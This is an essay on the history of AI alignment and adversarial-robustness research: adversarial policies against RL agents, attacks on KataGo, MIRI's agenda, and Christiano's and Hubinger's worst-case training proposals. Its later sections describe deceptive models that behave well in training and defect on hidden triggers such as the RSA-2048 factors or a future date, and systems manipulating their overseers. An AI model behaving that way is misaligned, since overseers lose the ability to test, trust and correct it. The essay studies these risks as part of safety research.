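By 2017, researchers were testing adversarial examples on RL agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Sandy Huang, Nicolas Papernot, Goodfellow and two colleagues altered the screen images that Atari-playing agents receive. They tried three attacks on agents trained with three RL algorithms, and all three kinds of agent were vulnerable. An image altered to fool one agent often fooled another trained on the same game, as had happened with classifiers. But the attacker still changed pixels directly. An agent in the real world would rarely face someone who can do that, though it could face people who change what it sees through their actions, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car.

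In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied a more realistic form of attack, in which one agent tries to fool another just by how it behaves. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, so this work came from the centre of academic agent-focused alignment.

They used four two-player games between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the players by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it. Freezing the victim makes the problem much simpler. The next state of the game depends on both players' actions, but when the victim's policy is fixed, the new opponent can treat the victim as part of the environment and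 use a standard RL algorithm to find the actions that win most often.

The attacker needed 20 million training steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had received. In the running game, the new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal one. It fell over and lay in a contorted heap without ever getting up, and the runner, which could easily have gone past, lost control and fell too.

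To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a runner that couldn't see its opponent. They replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% or less |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against a competent blocker but protected it almost completely from the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw, in the same way that an altered picture defeats a classifier.

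This result fits poorly with the theory of idealized agents, in which free information can't lower an agent's expected utility because the agent can always ignore it. Against a fixed opponent, an ideal runner would do at least as well when it could see the opponent as when it couldn't. The trained runner did far worse when it could see, because a neural network has no general ability to ignore information that doesn't help it. Someone who knew about image classifiers might well have predicted this failure, but it doesn't follow from MIRI's mathematics.

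Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in the running game, although they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. In a sumo match, where falling over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but two others were harder to beat, and the attacker did worse against them than normal opponents did. The attack was weaker still against four-legged robots, whose pose takes fewer numbers to describe. Gleave and colleagues connected this to a finding that classifiers are easier to attack when their inputs have more dimensions.

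They also tried the classifier researchers' usual defence, training the runner against its attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained a fresh attacker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. It won by lying in the way and tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so the defence may have removed the strangest weakness.

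The paper's acknowledgments list Olsson, Hendrycks and Song, for their comments, and Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's safety team, but none of its 37 references is about AI risk. It cites I. J. Good, one of the first to write about an intelligence explosion, only for his theorem about the value of information.

The link to alignment became explicit later. In 2022 Gleave helped found FAR.AI, a non-profit for AI safety research, which returned to the subject in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay reports an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. The attack won 97% of the time and took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This seriously challenges the assumption, which the essay attributes to much of the safety community, that capable systems will become robust without special effort. But KataGo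 is superhuman only at Go, so Steinhardt's 2014 claim about agents with broadly human abilities could still be true.

FAR.AI's essay argues that robustness matters because many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main one. If the main model is rewarded for satisfying the helper, it has an incentive to find the helper's adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a specific case, in which an agent fools the network that judges whether an office is clean. FAR.AI's essay gives subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that they never will.

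### Two safety teams at DeepMind

DeepMind did both kinds of research. Shane Legg, a co-founder, oversaw research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Pushmeet Kohli, who joined from Microsoft in 2017, led a group on robust and verified deep learning.

The AGI safety team and Kohli's group had very different training. Legg, Leike and Tom Everitt, three of the main AGI safety researchers, had written their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Kohli had trained in computer vision, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, a leading member of his group, in control theory. If a lineage depends partly on who taught whom, the AGI safety team had one of the clearest in the field, going directly back to the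 theory of ideal agents.

The teams also published on different subjects. Besides their reward modeling programme, Legg's researchers wrote in 2018 about measuring an agent's side effects and in 2019 about diagrams that show when an agent has an incentive to tamper with something. In 2018 Kohli's group showed that several defences for image classifiers had looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak. The group also developed a way to train networks whose robustness they could prove.

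That method, interval bound propagation, tracks a range of values through the network instead of the exact values from a single picture. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, and an attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If a positive result means "cat", the attacker can't change the label, because the whole range is positive. In a deep network the ranges grow at each layer and soon become too wide to be useful, so Sven Gowal and colleagues trained the network to keep them narrow.

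At least one team studied the safety of RL agents without any particular interest in utility maximizers, so the division was not simply between agents and classifiers. In another 2018 paper, Uesato, Kohli and colleagues looked for rare, catastrophic failures in RL agents that drove simulated cars and controlled simulated humanoids. Random testing could miss such failures entirely. The team found them much faster by studying earlier, less capable versions of the same agent and then testing the situations in which those had failed. They were concerned with cars and similar machines, and their method came from the statistics of rare events. Their work supports the sceptics' point that deep RL was attractive for its own sake.

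Explaining his motives to 80,000 Hours in 2019, Kohli said that reliability was part of designing AI properly, just as keeping a bridge up is part of designing a bridge. Steinhardt had made the same comparison in the first half of his essay, but then argued that advanced AI might need something more. The introduction that Kohli's group published to its research that March started from the history of software bugs.

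Three papers from one DeepMind team in 2018 and 2019, on reward modeling, side effects and incentives, share no authors with three from the other team, on weak attacks, provable robustness and rare failures. But a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team treated both kinds of work as parts of safety, which it divided into specification, robustness and assurance. By April 2020, Uesato, who had worked on the weak attacks, the rare failures and the bird-or-bicycle model, was writing with Krakovna, Leike and Legg about agents that exploit faulty objectives, and later that year about agents that tamper with their feedback.

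### One community, a bridge or a third line

Robustness and alignment researchers at DeepMind mostly didn't write papers together until 2020, though that is where one would most expect them to if the two groups had formed one community. Elsewhere, much of the apparent unity comes from Brown, Hendrycks, Olsson, Christiano and Steinhardt, who repeatedly wrote with or thanked one another. Most people who worked on adversarial examples had no such ties.

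"Bridge" is a better description of some of the work. Gleave and colleagues showed that a discovery about pictures also holds for agents, and Uesato brought his experience of attacking classifiers to a team that studied incentives. The word suits Steinhardt and Hendrycks less well, because they learned machine learning from machine-learning researchers, had some concern about AI safety early on, and chose classifiers as a good place to work on it. Neither began as a conventional robustness researcher who later encountered alignment, or as an agent theorist who later encountered image classifiers. They resemble Chloe and Dev, the invented researchers who studied snowy road signs after reading *Superintelligence*, although there is less evidence for Hendrycks's early motive than for Steinhardt's.

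By 2021 this third line had several marks of a lineage: a founding text (*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*), a favourite problem (systems that don't know when they are wrong), and a teacher and student (Steinhardt and Hendrycks). But it was not independent of the older alignment community. Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in person and in print, and had repeated one of Yudkowsky's main arguments. One could reasonably call the third line a branch of the core community, though its researchers found little use for that community's mathematics.

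The third line is also hard to see in reference lists. Going by their citations, the contest and *Adversarial Policies* would both look separate from AI-risk writing, yet Christiano co-wrote the contest paper and Russell co-wrote *Adversarial Policies*. Other robustness papers from after 2015 may have had similar unstated motives, but only a limited number, because people who worried about advanced AI tended to leave other evidence, such as essays, advisory work and acknowledgements of one another. That evidence points to perhaps a dozen people before 2020, in a field where Gilmer and colleagues had counted more than fifty papers on defences alone by 2018.

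## How alignment writers treated research on image classifiers

Few people before 2020 wrote about both image classifiers and the theory of agents, but agent-focused researchers still used the classifier papers, as MIRI did in 2016, Christiano in 2018 and Evan Hubinger in 2019. They wanted to use the research to check or restrain a very capable agent, a purpose that most classifier researchers had never mentioned. Other alignment writers doubted that the research mattered much, or thought it did but left the work to others.

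### MIRI and the tank classifier

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out MIRI's second agenda a month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. The first of its eight problems starts with a parable about an image classifier. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well that researchers grow suspicious. They find that every Soviet tank in the training pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. Thomas Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier had identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made.

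Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that notices when its training pictures fit more than one rule and asks a person about the unclear cases. *Inductive ambiguity*, an article on the same problem, points out that a person given the tank pictures might ask which of the possible categories you meant, or draw new pictures that distinguish them.

The most promising method they found was KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", which three other computer scientists had proposed in 2008. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit all the data so far, and labels a picture only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label.

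Suppose the learner has four hypotheses about what makes a tank Soviet: its shape, the brightness of the picture, trees in the background, or the angle of the camera. All four fit the training pictures. The learner then gets a picture of an American tank in sunshine. The shape hypothesis predicts "American" and the brightness hypothesis predicts "Soviet", so the learner requests the correct label, which rules out brightness. Every request rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner makes at most three requests and never gives a wrong label.

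The guarantee holds only if one of the four hypotheses is right, and efficient versions of the method existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, which excluded neural networks. But the method came close to the safety standard Taylor and colleagues had in mind: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Most researchers who worked on ordinary image classifiers would have been happy with a method that was right 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues thought such a method would be no use to them, because a single error could be very harmful.

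Classifier research also appears under two of the other problems. One is how to give a system a "conservative" concept. Suppose people show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make the object its classifier rates most likely to be a screwdriver. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2014 that this kind of search produces adversarial examples, so the system might make something very odd. Training the classifier on odd examples helps only up to a point, because people find them hard to label and others will usually still fool the network.

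The other problem is how a person could oversee a system that might be hiding something. For instance, a program that writes novels could plagiarize one and disguise the copying so well that no reader would notice. Taylor and colleagues hoped that an overseer could look at the system's internal reasons for a decision, and cited the 2013 papers by Simonyan, Zeiler, Fergus and others on visualizing image networks. They considered these techniques preliminary, and said that nobody had yet dealt with a system that could manipulate the person inspecting it.

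MIRI knew this literature. Its agenda cites work on visualization and adversarial examples, and uses older security research on spammers to explain what would happen if the Soviets began disguising their tanks. The main adversarial-example papers from 2013 to 2017 cite nothing by MIRI.

MIRI also treated the classifier that asks about tanks as a small model of an agent that asks before it does something drastic. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post announcing the agenda, lists ambiguity identification as a problem about "act-based agents", hypothetical systems that base their behaviour on what their users want in the short term. Taylor and colleagues introduced the problem by saying that human values are complex and that a system would have to learn them from examples. When Taylor explained the agenda to a general audience in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), ambiguity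 identification was the only problem she covered in technical detail.

Taylor and colleagues at MIRI acknowledged that Amodei's group had described a very similar problem under the name distribution shift, and said that the underlying technical challenge was the same. But the two groups seem to have reached this question about classifiers through different work. MIRI took its version from its 2014 agenda on idealized agents, while Amodei came to his through speech recognizers that failed on unfamiliar accents.

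### Christiano and the worst case

In February 2018 Christiano published an essay on how to make sure a system never fails too badly, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Good average performance isn't enough if a single failure of a powerful system could do irreversible damage. He considered the difficulty of preventing such failures one of the most likely reasons people might be unable to align AI built with ordinary machine learning.

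Christiano's goal was harder than that of the robustness researchers because he had in mind systems more capable than people, but easier because he didn't need to prevent every mistake. He separated benign failures, in which a system is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it applies its intelligence to something actively bad. A car that mistakes a picture of a stop sign for a speed limit has failed benignly, even if it hurts many people. Robustness researchers would count that as a failure, but Christiano was willing to set it aside.

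He described three approaches and gave two technical papers as examples of each. Five of the six papers were about image classifiers.

| Approach | Example from classifier research | What Christiano wanted from it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method | An adversary that finds inputs on which a system would act malignly, so that people can train it not to | The adversary will miss some |
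| Verification | The provable defence by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | A certificate that no such input exists | Nobody can write down exactly what counts as malign |
| Transparency | Feature visualization | A view of what a model is thinking, which might reveal when it would turn malign | People may not understand a model smarter than they are |

Christiano illustrated the obstacle to adversarial training by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. The world is much more complicated than any training procedure, so it would eventually produce failures that the adversary had no time to find.

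Verification departed further from the classifier work. For handwritten digits, the property to prove is easy to state: no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters the label. There is no comparable formula for a system never betraying its users. Christiano's best answer was to replace the formula with a slow, trusted overseer, which helps only if such an overseer is already available.

He based his argument for transparency on how training works. A network becomes intelligent only because training rewards it for doing well on the training data. A part that never does anything on that data can't have become intelligent, so it can't carry out a clever plan. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that was already running in training, where people can look for it. He compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens check only the answers, they will conclude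 that people reliably do as they are told, but if they could look inside people's heads, they might find that people obey out of fear and would behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape.

All three approaches would work better with an overseer smarter than the model in training. Christiano hoped to create one by "amplification", in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an earlier model. He was more hopeful about reliability than most of his colleagues, and thought they were pessimistic partly because they imagined an overseer much less intelligent than the model.

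Christiano also said that he was writing as an outsider who didn't work in any of these areas. This is good evidence that one of the best-connected alignment researchers regarded classifier robustness and interpretability as other people's fields in early 2018. But later that year he joined Brown and Carlini in organizing the contest with birds and bicycles.

One reader of the essay replied that an adversary would have to find every way an agent could fail, because a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and that you could never be confident the search was complete. The reader thought interpretability would add some safety but not guarantee it.

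Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, later tried the first approach. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, said in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, that he divided alignment into two main parts: supervising systems whose outputs are hard to judge, and avoiding rare catastrophes. He credited the division to Christiano. His group also took its reason for using adversarial training from Christiano, though the method came from image research. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. They paid people to find injuries it missed, gave them a tool to help, and trained the classifier on what they found. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes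 with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but people could still find failures.

### Hubinger and the goals a model might hide

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) moved Christiano's idea much further away from image classifiers. Hubinger did the research at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. He worried that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one people trained it on. Making the two match is the problem of "inner alignment". In the worst case, the model would detect that it was in training and behave well until training ended.

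Ordinary adversarial training would probably not catch a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has published the factors of this huge number, so the adversary would have to find them itself to trigger the bad behaviour, which is far beyond any existing computer. The model only has to multiply two numbers in its input and check the result. If someone published the primes years later, the model would recognize them and change its behaviour. The date could also be the trigger, because an adversary in 2019 can't show the model a real newspaper from 2025.

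The remedy was to relax the adversary's task. It would no longer have to produce an actual input, only a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger called the descriptions pseudo-inputs, following Christiano. An overseer, perhaps a person assisted by copies of the model, would then estimate two probabilities, and the training process would penalize the model by their product:

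penalty = P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it does).

If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.009. Hubinger added the first probability. Christiano had needed to ban unfair descriptions, such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Under Hubinger's formula the adversary can propose them, but they add very little to the penalty if almost no real input fits them.

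"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here, much like Christiano's "malign". A model can make ordinary mistakes or do nothing interesting and still be acceptable, so even a classifier that labeled every picture an ostrich could qualify.

Hubinger also calculated how much ordinary testing can show. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all n occasions in training, and people then use it m times in exactly the same kind of situation. If you began with no idea of its failure rate, and considered every rate equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is

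m / (n + m + 1).

After a million good results, the risk of misbehavior is about 1% over the next ten thousand uses and about 50% over the next million. A deceptive model that couldn't tell use from training might still misbehave at random and, by luck, do so only after training. If it misbehaved at the best rate for this strategy and got through training, its chance of misbehaving in use would be m / (n + m), where n is the number of good results and m is the number of later uses. This is almost the same as the risk above. Testing can therefore be reassuring if the model can't tell use from training, but the formula is useless for a model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain factorization or date.

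Nearly everything then depends on the second probability in the penalty. The overseer can't observe what the model does with an input that nobody can produce, so it has to predict the model's behaviour by examining the model itself. Hubinger concluded that transparency was the core problem. He wanted tools that would reveal what a model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions and what its objective is. In a footnote he cited Activation Atlases as an early step towards extracting a model's picture of the world. Activation Atlases, a 2019 Distill article by Shan Carter, Olah and others, maps what an image classifier has learned. Hubinger said it was unclear whether such methods would work on much more powerful systems.

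The classifier research therefore supplied the outline of the plan but no way to tell what a system is trying to achieve, which the plan needed most. Adversarial training for images deals with inputs that someone can construct, and feature visualization shows what a unit responds to. The following year Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and at least five of them explicitly relied on transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training or microscope AI. In DeepMind's earlier programme on reward modeling, Leike and colleagues had similarly listed testing, interpretability and formal verification among five ways to increase people's trust in an agent.

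### What alignment writers thought was relevant

Many alignment researchers considered image classifiers less important than agents because classifiers don't act. Adam Gleave, who had extended work on adversarial examples to simulated robots, said in a 2020 AXRP interview that a classifier only outputs a label, which has no direct effect on the world. He thought the robustness of a system trained by RL to take actions might therefore matter much more. This view is reasonable, but many systems that can cause harm, such as a car's automatic emergency brake, combine a classifier with a simple rule that acts on the label.

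Rohin Shah, who edited a widely read newsletter on alignment research, wrote in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) that he had barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation or adversarial examples. He considered all three relevant to alignment, but he hadn't been following those fields and couldn't summarize them well. Because it was Shah's job to follow alignment research, this supports the idea of a separate lineage better than a hostile judgement would have.

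Shah's review includes a few paragraphs on adversarial examples. He accepted the main claim of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* after reading the published responses to it. He called robustness inside an ε-ball an interesting unsolved problem but "in no way a realistic threat model". He then argued that robustness to every possible mistake is too much to ask, since people don't achieve it either, and that for safety it is enough that an agent always tries to do what its users want. Adversarial examples serve as an introduction in the review, which goes straight on to Christiano's and Hubinger's plans because the problem Shah thought needed solving was about agents.

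Shah's newsletter had given the subject more space. *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018) lists as its first highlight Gilmer and colleagues' critique of unrealistic attacks on classifiers. The summary is signed "Dan H", presumably Dan Hendrycks. Newsletter readers could therefore learn about the debate within months, but from someone who already worked in both areas.

In 2019 Catherine Olsson noted that agent foundations and adversarial-examples research had run into the same trouble explaining why they mattered. She made the comparison when she shared her essay on robustness researchers' motives with alignment readers. The essay distinguished unsolved research problems from real threats, a distinction she said she had borrowed from Abram Demski of MIRI. Demski had been explaining why MIRI studied agents that are part of the world they reason about. He wanted readers to see this work more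 as an intellectual puzzle that might clear up a confusion than as one step in a worked-out strategy for making AI safe.

The parallel between MIRI's research and work on small perturbations is a good one, because Nate Soares had told Open Philanthropy that MIRI didn't choose problems by working back from particular failures, and Goodfellow defended small perturbations as basic science. Olsson's essay also brought an idea from MIRI into robustness research, which was rare. The idea was a way to describe research, and she didn't need any of MIRI's mathematics to use it.

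Alignment writers also applied the idea of adversarial examples to people. In 2018 Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to alignment forums, suggested that human values might work only in familiar circumstances, as a classifier does, and that a capable AI could find arguments or situations that make people endorse terrible things. He was puzzled that he seemed to be the first to publicize the comparison. In reply, Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs but thought the solutions would be quite different from those for neural networks.

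### Critch's ranking and later criticism

In November 2020, Andrew Critch, who had co-written MIRI's 2016 agenda, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. In it he scored ten fields, including work on distribution shift, by how much he thought research in each would help to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

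| Field | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| RL with several agents | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reducing side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch ranked robustness last, tied with the research on learning human preferences that Christiano and Leike had made central to alignment. He ranked interpretability first, tied with research on accountability. The ranking therefore doesn't favour agents over classifiers. He scored robustness low because he expected companies to use progress mostly to release more AI products sooner, and because he thought researchers in the field seldom reflected on society and human values and so overlooked the consequences of the technology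 they were helping to build. He also didn't consider the field neglected, because companies need reliable products and so have a strong incentive to do the research themselves. He rated interpretability highly because it helps to show that governments' demands for understandable AI are reasonable and possible to meet.

Critch still considered robustness worth learning about. If society performs an AI operation a million times, each one must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe for there to be even a 55% chance that all of them are. That would be hard to know from a thousand successful trials in a controlled setting, especially since the conditions of use keep changing. By Hubinger's formula, even if nothing changed, a thousand successes would leave a 99.9% chance of at least one failure in the next million uses.

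In the comments, Christiano disputed the low score. Suppose a company will release a product once it is 99% reliable. In Critch's view, research that makes this possible two years sooner brings the release forward by two years but leaves the product no more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and so would use some of the progress to make the product more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates real release decisions, so he was happy to treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data, and their disagreement about how companies behave has no bearing on whether classifiers resemble agents.

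Christiano also pointed out that the problem Critch described, testing a property in training and needing it to hold afterwards, more or less defines research on distribution shift. If Critch thought that problem important, it was odd that he gave the field that studies it a score of one out of ten.

Alex Ray, who had helped build Safety Gym at OpenAI, gave the harshest judgement. Ray remembered whole rooms of conference posters on variations of ε-ball attacks and defences, nearly all of which wrongly claimed to help with safety, alignment, robustness or generalization. Ray also argued that adversarial training mostly makes a system more capable, since it removes only the errors that researchers can see. This account is one person's recollection, but it describes robustness researchers claiming that their work was relevant to alignment and an alignment researcher rejecting the claim.

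FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that alignment researchers had taken robustness too lightly because they expected it to come with greater capability. The essay's figures for image classifiers suggest that it does not. By 2022, the best provable defence for ImageNet classified 77.8% of pictures correctly when an attacker could make a minute change to them, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network on unaltered pictures. The figure fell to 54.6% when the attacker could make changes three times as large, which were still too small for a person to see.

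FAR.AI also considered the risk high for alignment plans that train an agent on a learned reward. It considered the risk lower for plans that train a system to imitate people or inspect a finished system, because these give the main system a less direct incentive to fool its helper.

FAR.AI's account of the community is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 statement that AI safety researchers had always been extremely pessimistic about reliability. FAR.AI and Christiano may have been describing different worries. People could despair of ever guaranteeing how a superintelligent agent would behave, as Christiano's colleagues did, and still expect it to recognize a slightly altered picture of a cat. Steinhardt's confidence in 2014 fits FAR.AI's description, and Critch's view that companies would deal with robustness themselves partly fits it. Even FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about designing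 alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable networks than about making networks robust, partly because so many machine-learning researchers were already working on robustness.

### What counts of papers can measure

Several people have tried to survey alignment research by counting papers. Counts could correct for the unusual visibility of Christiano and Hubinger, but they depend heavily on which papers the compilers included.

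Shah considered about 500 articles for his review and linked to more than 300. Sorting the links by topic would show many more on agents than on adversarial examples, mostly because he chose not to cover fields he didn't follow. The difference therefore wouldn't be independent evidence that alignment researchers neglected those fields.

In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI. They wanted work that was motivated by making such AI turn out well and that contributed substantially to understanding how. The rule is sensible for a reading list, but it presupposes an answer to whether the lineages were separate. It would exclude Mądry's 2017 paper, however useful alignment researchers found the results, but could include a similar paper by Steinhardt.

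Gavin Leech took nearly the opposite approach the same year, arguing that academics contribute a lot to AI safety. He estimated how many work on relevant subjects, whatever their reasons, and discounted their work for being less directly useful. His conclusion depends on the size of the discount, which nobody knows how to measure.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose that in one year agent-focused researchers write 60 papers, people like Steinhardt write 10 on robustness, and academics with no interest in advanced AI write another 200 on robustness.

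| Rule | Robustness papers counted | All papers counted | Robustness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive must concern advanced AI | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| Topic must be relevant | 210 | 270 | 78% |
| Topic must be relevant, outsiders' papers count a tenth | 30 | 90 | 33% |

The same year of research could support the view that alignment ignored robustness or that robustness dominated safety.

Jan Kirchner and colleagues used a more automated method in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They collected alignment forum posts and technical papers, and used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, value alignment and AI governance. Agent alignment covers systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement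 learning, while tool alignment covers systems that only turn an input into an output.

The groups named "agent alignment" and "tool alignment" suggest that by 2022 alignment research was not only about agents, but they do not necessarily match the division between agents and classifiers. The algorithm was set to produce five groups, and people named them afterwards. The typical tool by then was a language model, so growth in tool alignment's share over the years need not reflect any interest in images. The collection also began from sources that alignment researchers already used, and most papers by robustness researchers were never in it. It can therefore show how topics divide within alignment research, but not whether most robustness researchers belonged to a separate field.

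Classifying papers by motive is also difficult because authors don't always reveal their motives. In a later post for alignment readers, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks had written with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, was meant for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Someone who classified the paper by its text alone might underestimate how much existential risk motivated it. Hendrycks also told these readers that some of the paper's topics, such as honest AI, were well known in the alignment community, while others, such as adversarial robustness, were well known in the broader machine-learning community. Although he had spent years writing for both communities, he still saw them as familiar with different parts of the subject.

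## Whether the classifier research counts for or against the claim

People who agree about where the classifier researchers came from can still disagree about whether agent framings steered the core alignment community. If the researchers were outsiders, their work has no bearing on the claim, unless they serve as a comparison group, in which case it may support the claim. If they were members of the core community, their work weakens the claim. But if the core community is defined by its interest in agents, the claim is true by definition, and no research on classifiers could count for or against it.

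### The argument from exemption

The claim is about one community, so what outsiders did can't refute it. If someone says a village owes its dialect to Norwegian settlers, different speech in a nearby village that Norwegians never settled doesn't prove them wrong. A critic of the core community can likewise admire the work of Szegedy, Biggio and Mądry and still reply that the claim isn't about them.

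The argument seems right for those three. Its weakest point is the assumption that everyone who studied classifiers was an outsider. Steinhardt had cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky and worried about "agent-like" AI before he published on robustness, and Olah was helping to write a safety agenda by 2016. Their choice of subject is therefore not enough reason to exempt them.

The exemption also makes the claim less important. If universities and companies were going to study classifiers anyway, steering a few dozen people towards agents may have had little effect on what people learned. A critic could reply that the core community would have asked different questions about the same networks, as Christiano did when he distinguished malign failures from incompetence. This is plausible, but nobody did that research, so there is little evidence either way.

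### The argument from counterexamples

Sceptics of the claim can point to the overlap between the groups. Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt had all dealt with MIRI, yet they co-wrote an agenda that included distribution shift and advised a funder that supported some robustness research. If agent framings had strongly constrained the community, its best-connected members shouldn't have been so free to work on something else.

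The fact that some core members studied classifiers refutes the view that nobody in the core could think beyond agents. It doesn't show that the agent framing had little effect. An advertising campaign can double a product's sales even though most people who see it buy nothing, and the framing could likewise have made RL experiments much more common without making them universal. To argue that the effect was small, a sceptic needs to know what proportion of members studied classifiers and what that proportion would have been without the framing.

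Studying a classifier also doesn't show that someone was free of the agent framing. MIRI's problem about tanks was a small model of an agent that asks before it acts, and Hubinger wanted transparency tools to detect hidden goals. The agent framing could have influenced what these researchers wanted from classifier research without stopping them from using it.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes a partial shift towards practical, empirical alignment research around the time OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. He calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* an early step, and says the main arguments that persuaded the community came from Christiano's public writing. Christiano had earlier written several papers on agent foundations, so the change came from established alignment researchers as well as newcomers.

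Morgan S (2026) gives a similar history in *Prosaic AI alignment*. The title comes from a 2016 essay in which Christiano argued that people might build advanced AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that researchers should prepare for this case. Morgan S considers that essay and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* foundational texts of an increasingly empirical field.

A critic could therefore say that agent framings were dominant until about 2015 and weaker afterwards. This would account for most of the counterexamples, but it would seriously weaken the claim as an explanation for the experiments on RL agents, which came mostly after 2015.

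Ngo's dates are probably more reliable than his explanations. He wrote to hold alignment researchers accountable for speeding up AI, and he openly gives less weight to people's stated motives than most of that community does.

### When the core is defined by its framing

If a critic counts people as core only when they study agents, the claim that agent framings steered the core community becomes nearly true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Steinhardt, for example, would count as core when he writes about reward hacking but not when he publishes a robust classifier.

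The objection is sound if the critic defines the community that way, but few people would do so openly. Critics are more likely to use a definition that only looks neutral. Tan Zhi Xuan argued in *AI alignment, philosophical pluralism, and the relevance of non-Western philosophy* (2020) that alignment researchers drew on a narrow set of philosophical ideas. Xuan based this picture of the field on what the Alignment Newsletter highlighted and what people discussed on the Alignment Forum.

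Shah replied that his newsletter's highlights depended heavily on what he thought important and what he understood. He thought the newsletter was still a fair way to judge the community, but that it would make the field look narrower than it was. He said that someone who went by Stuart Russell's opinion of what mattered would get a very different picture. Xuan agreed, and said that the publications of Russell's centre at Berkeley showed more of the variety Xuan wanted. Shah also said that he hadn't followed research on adversarial examples, so a critic who used his newsletter to define the field would exclude much of that research before asking whether anyone had neglected it.

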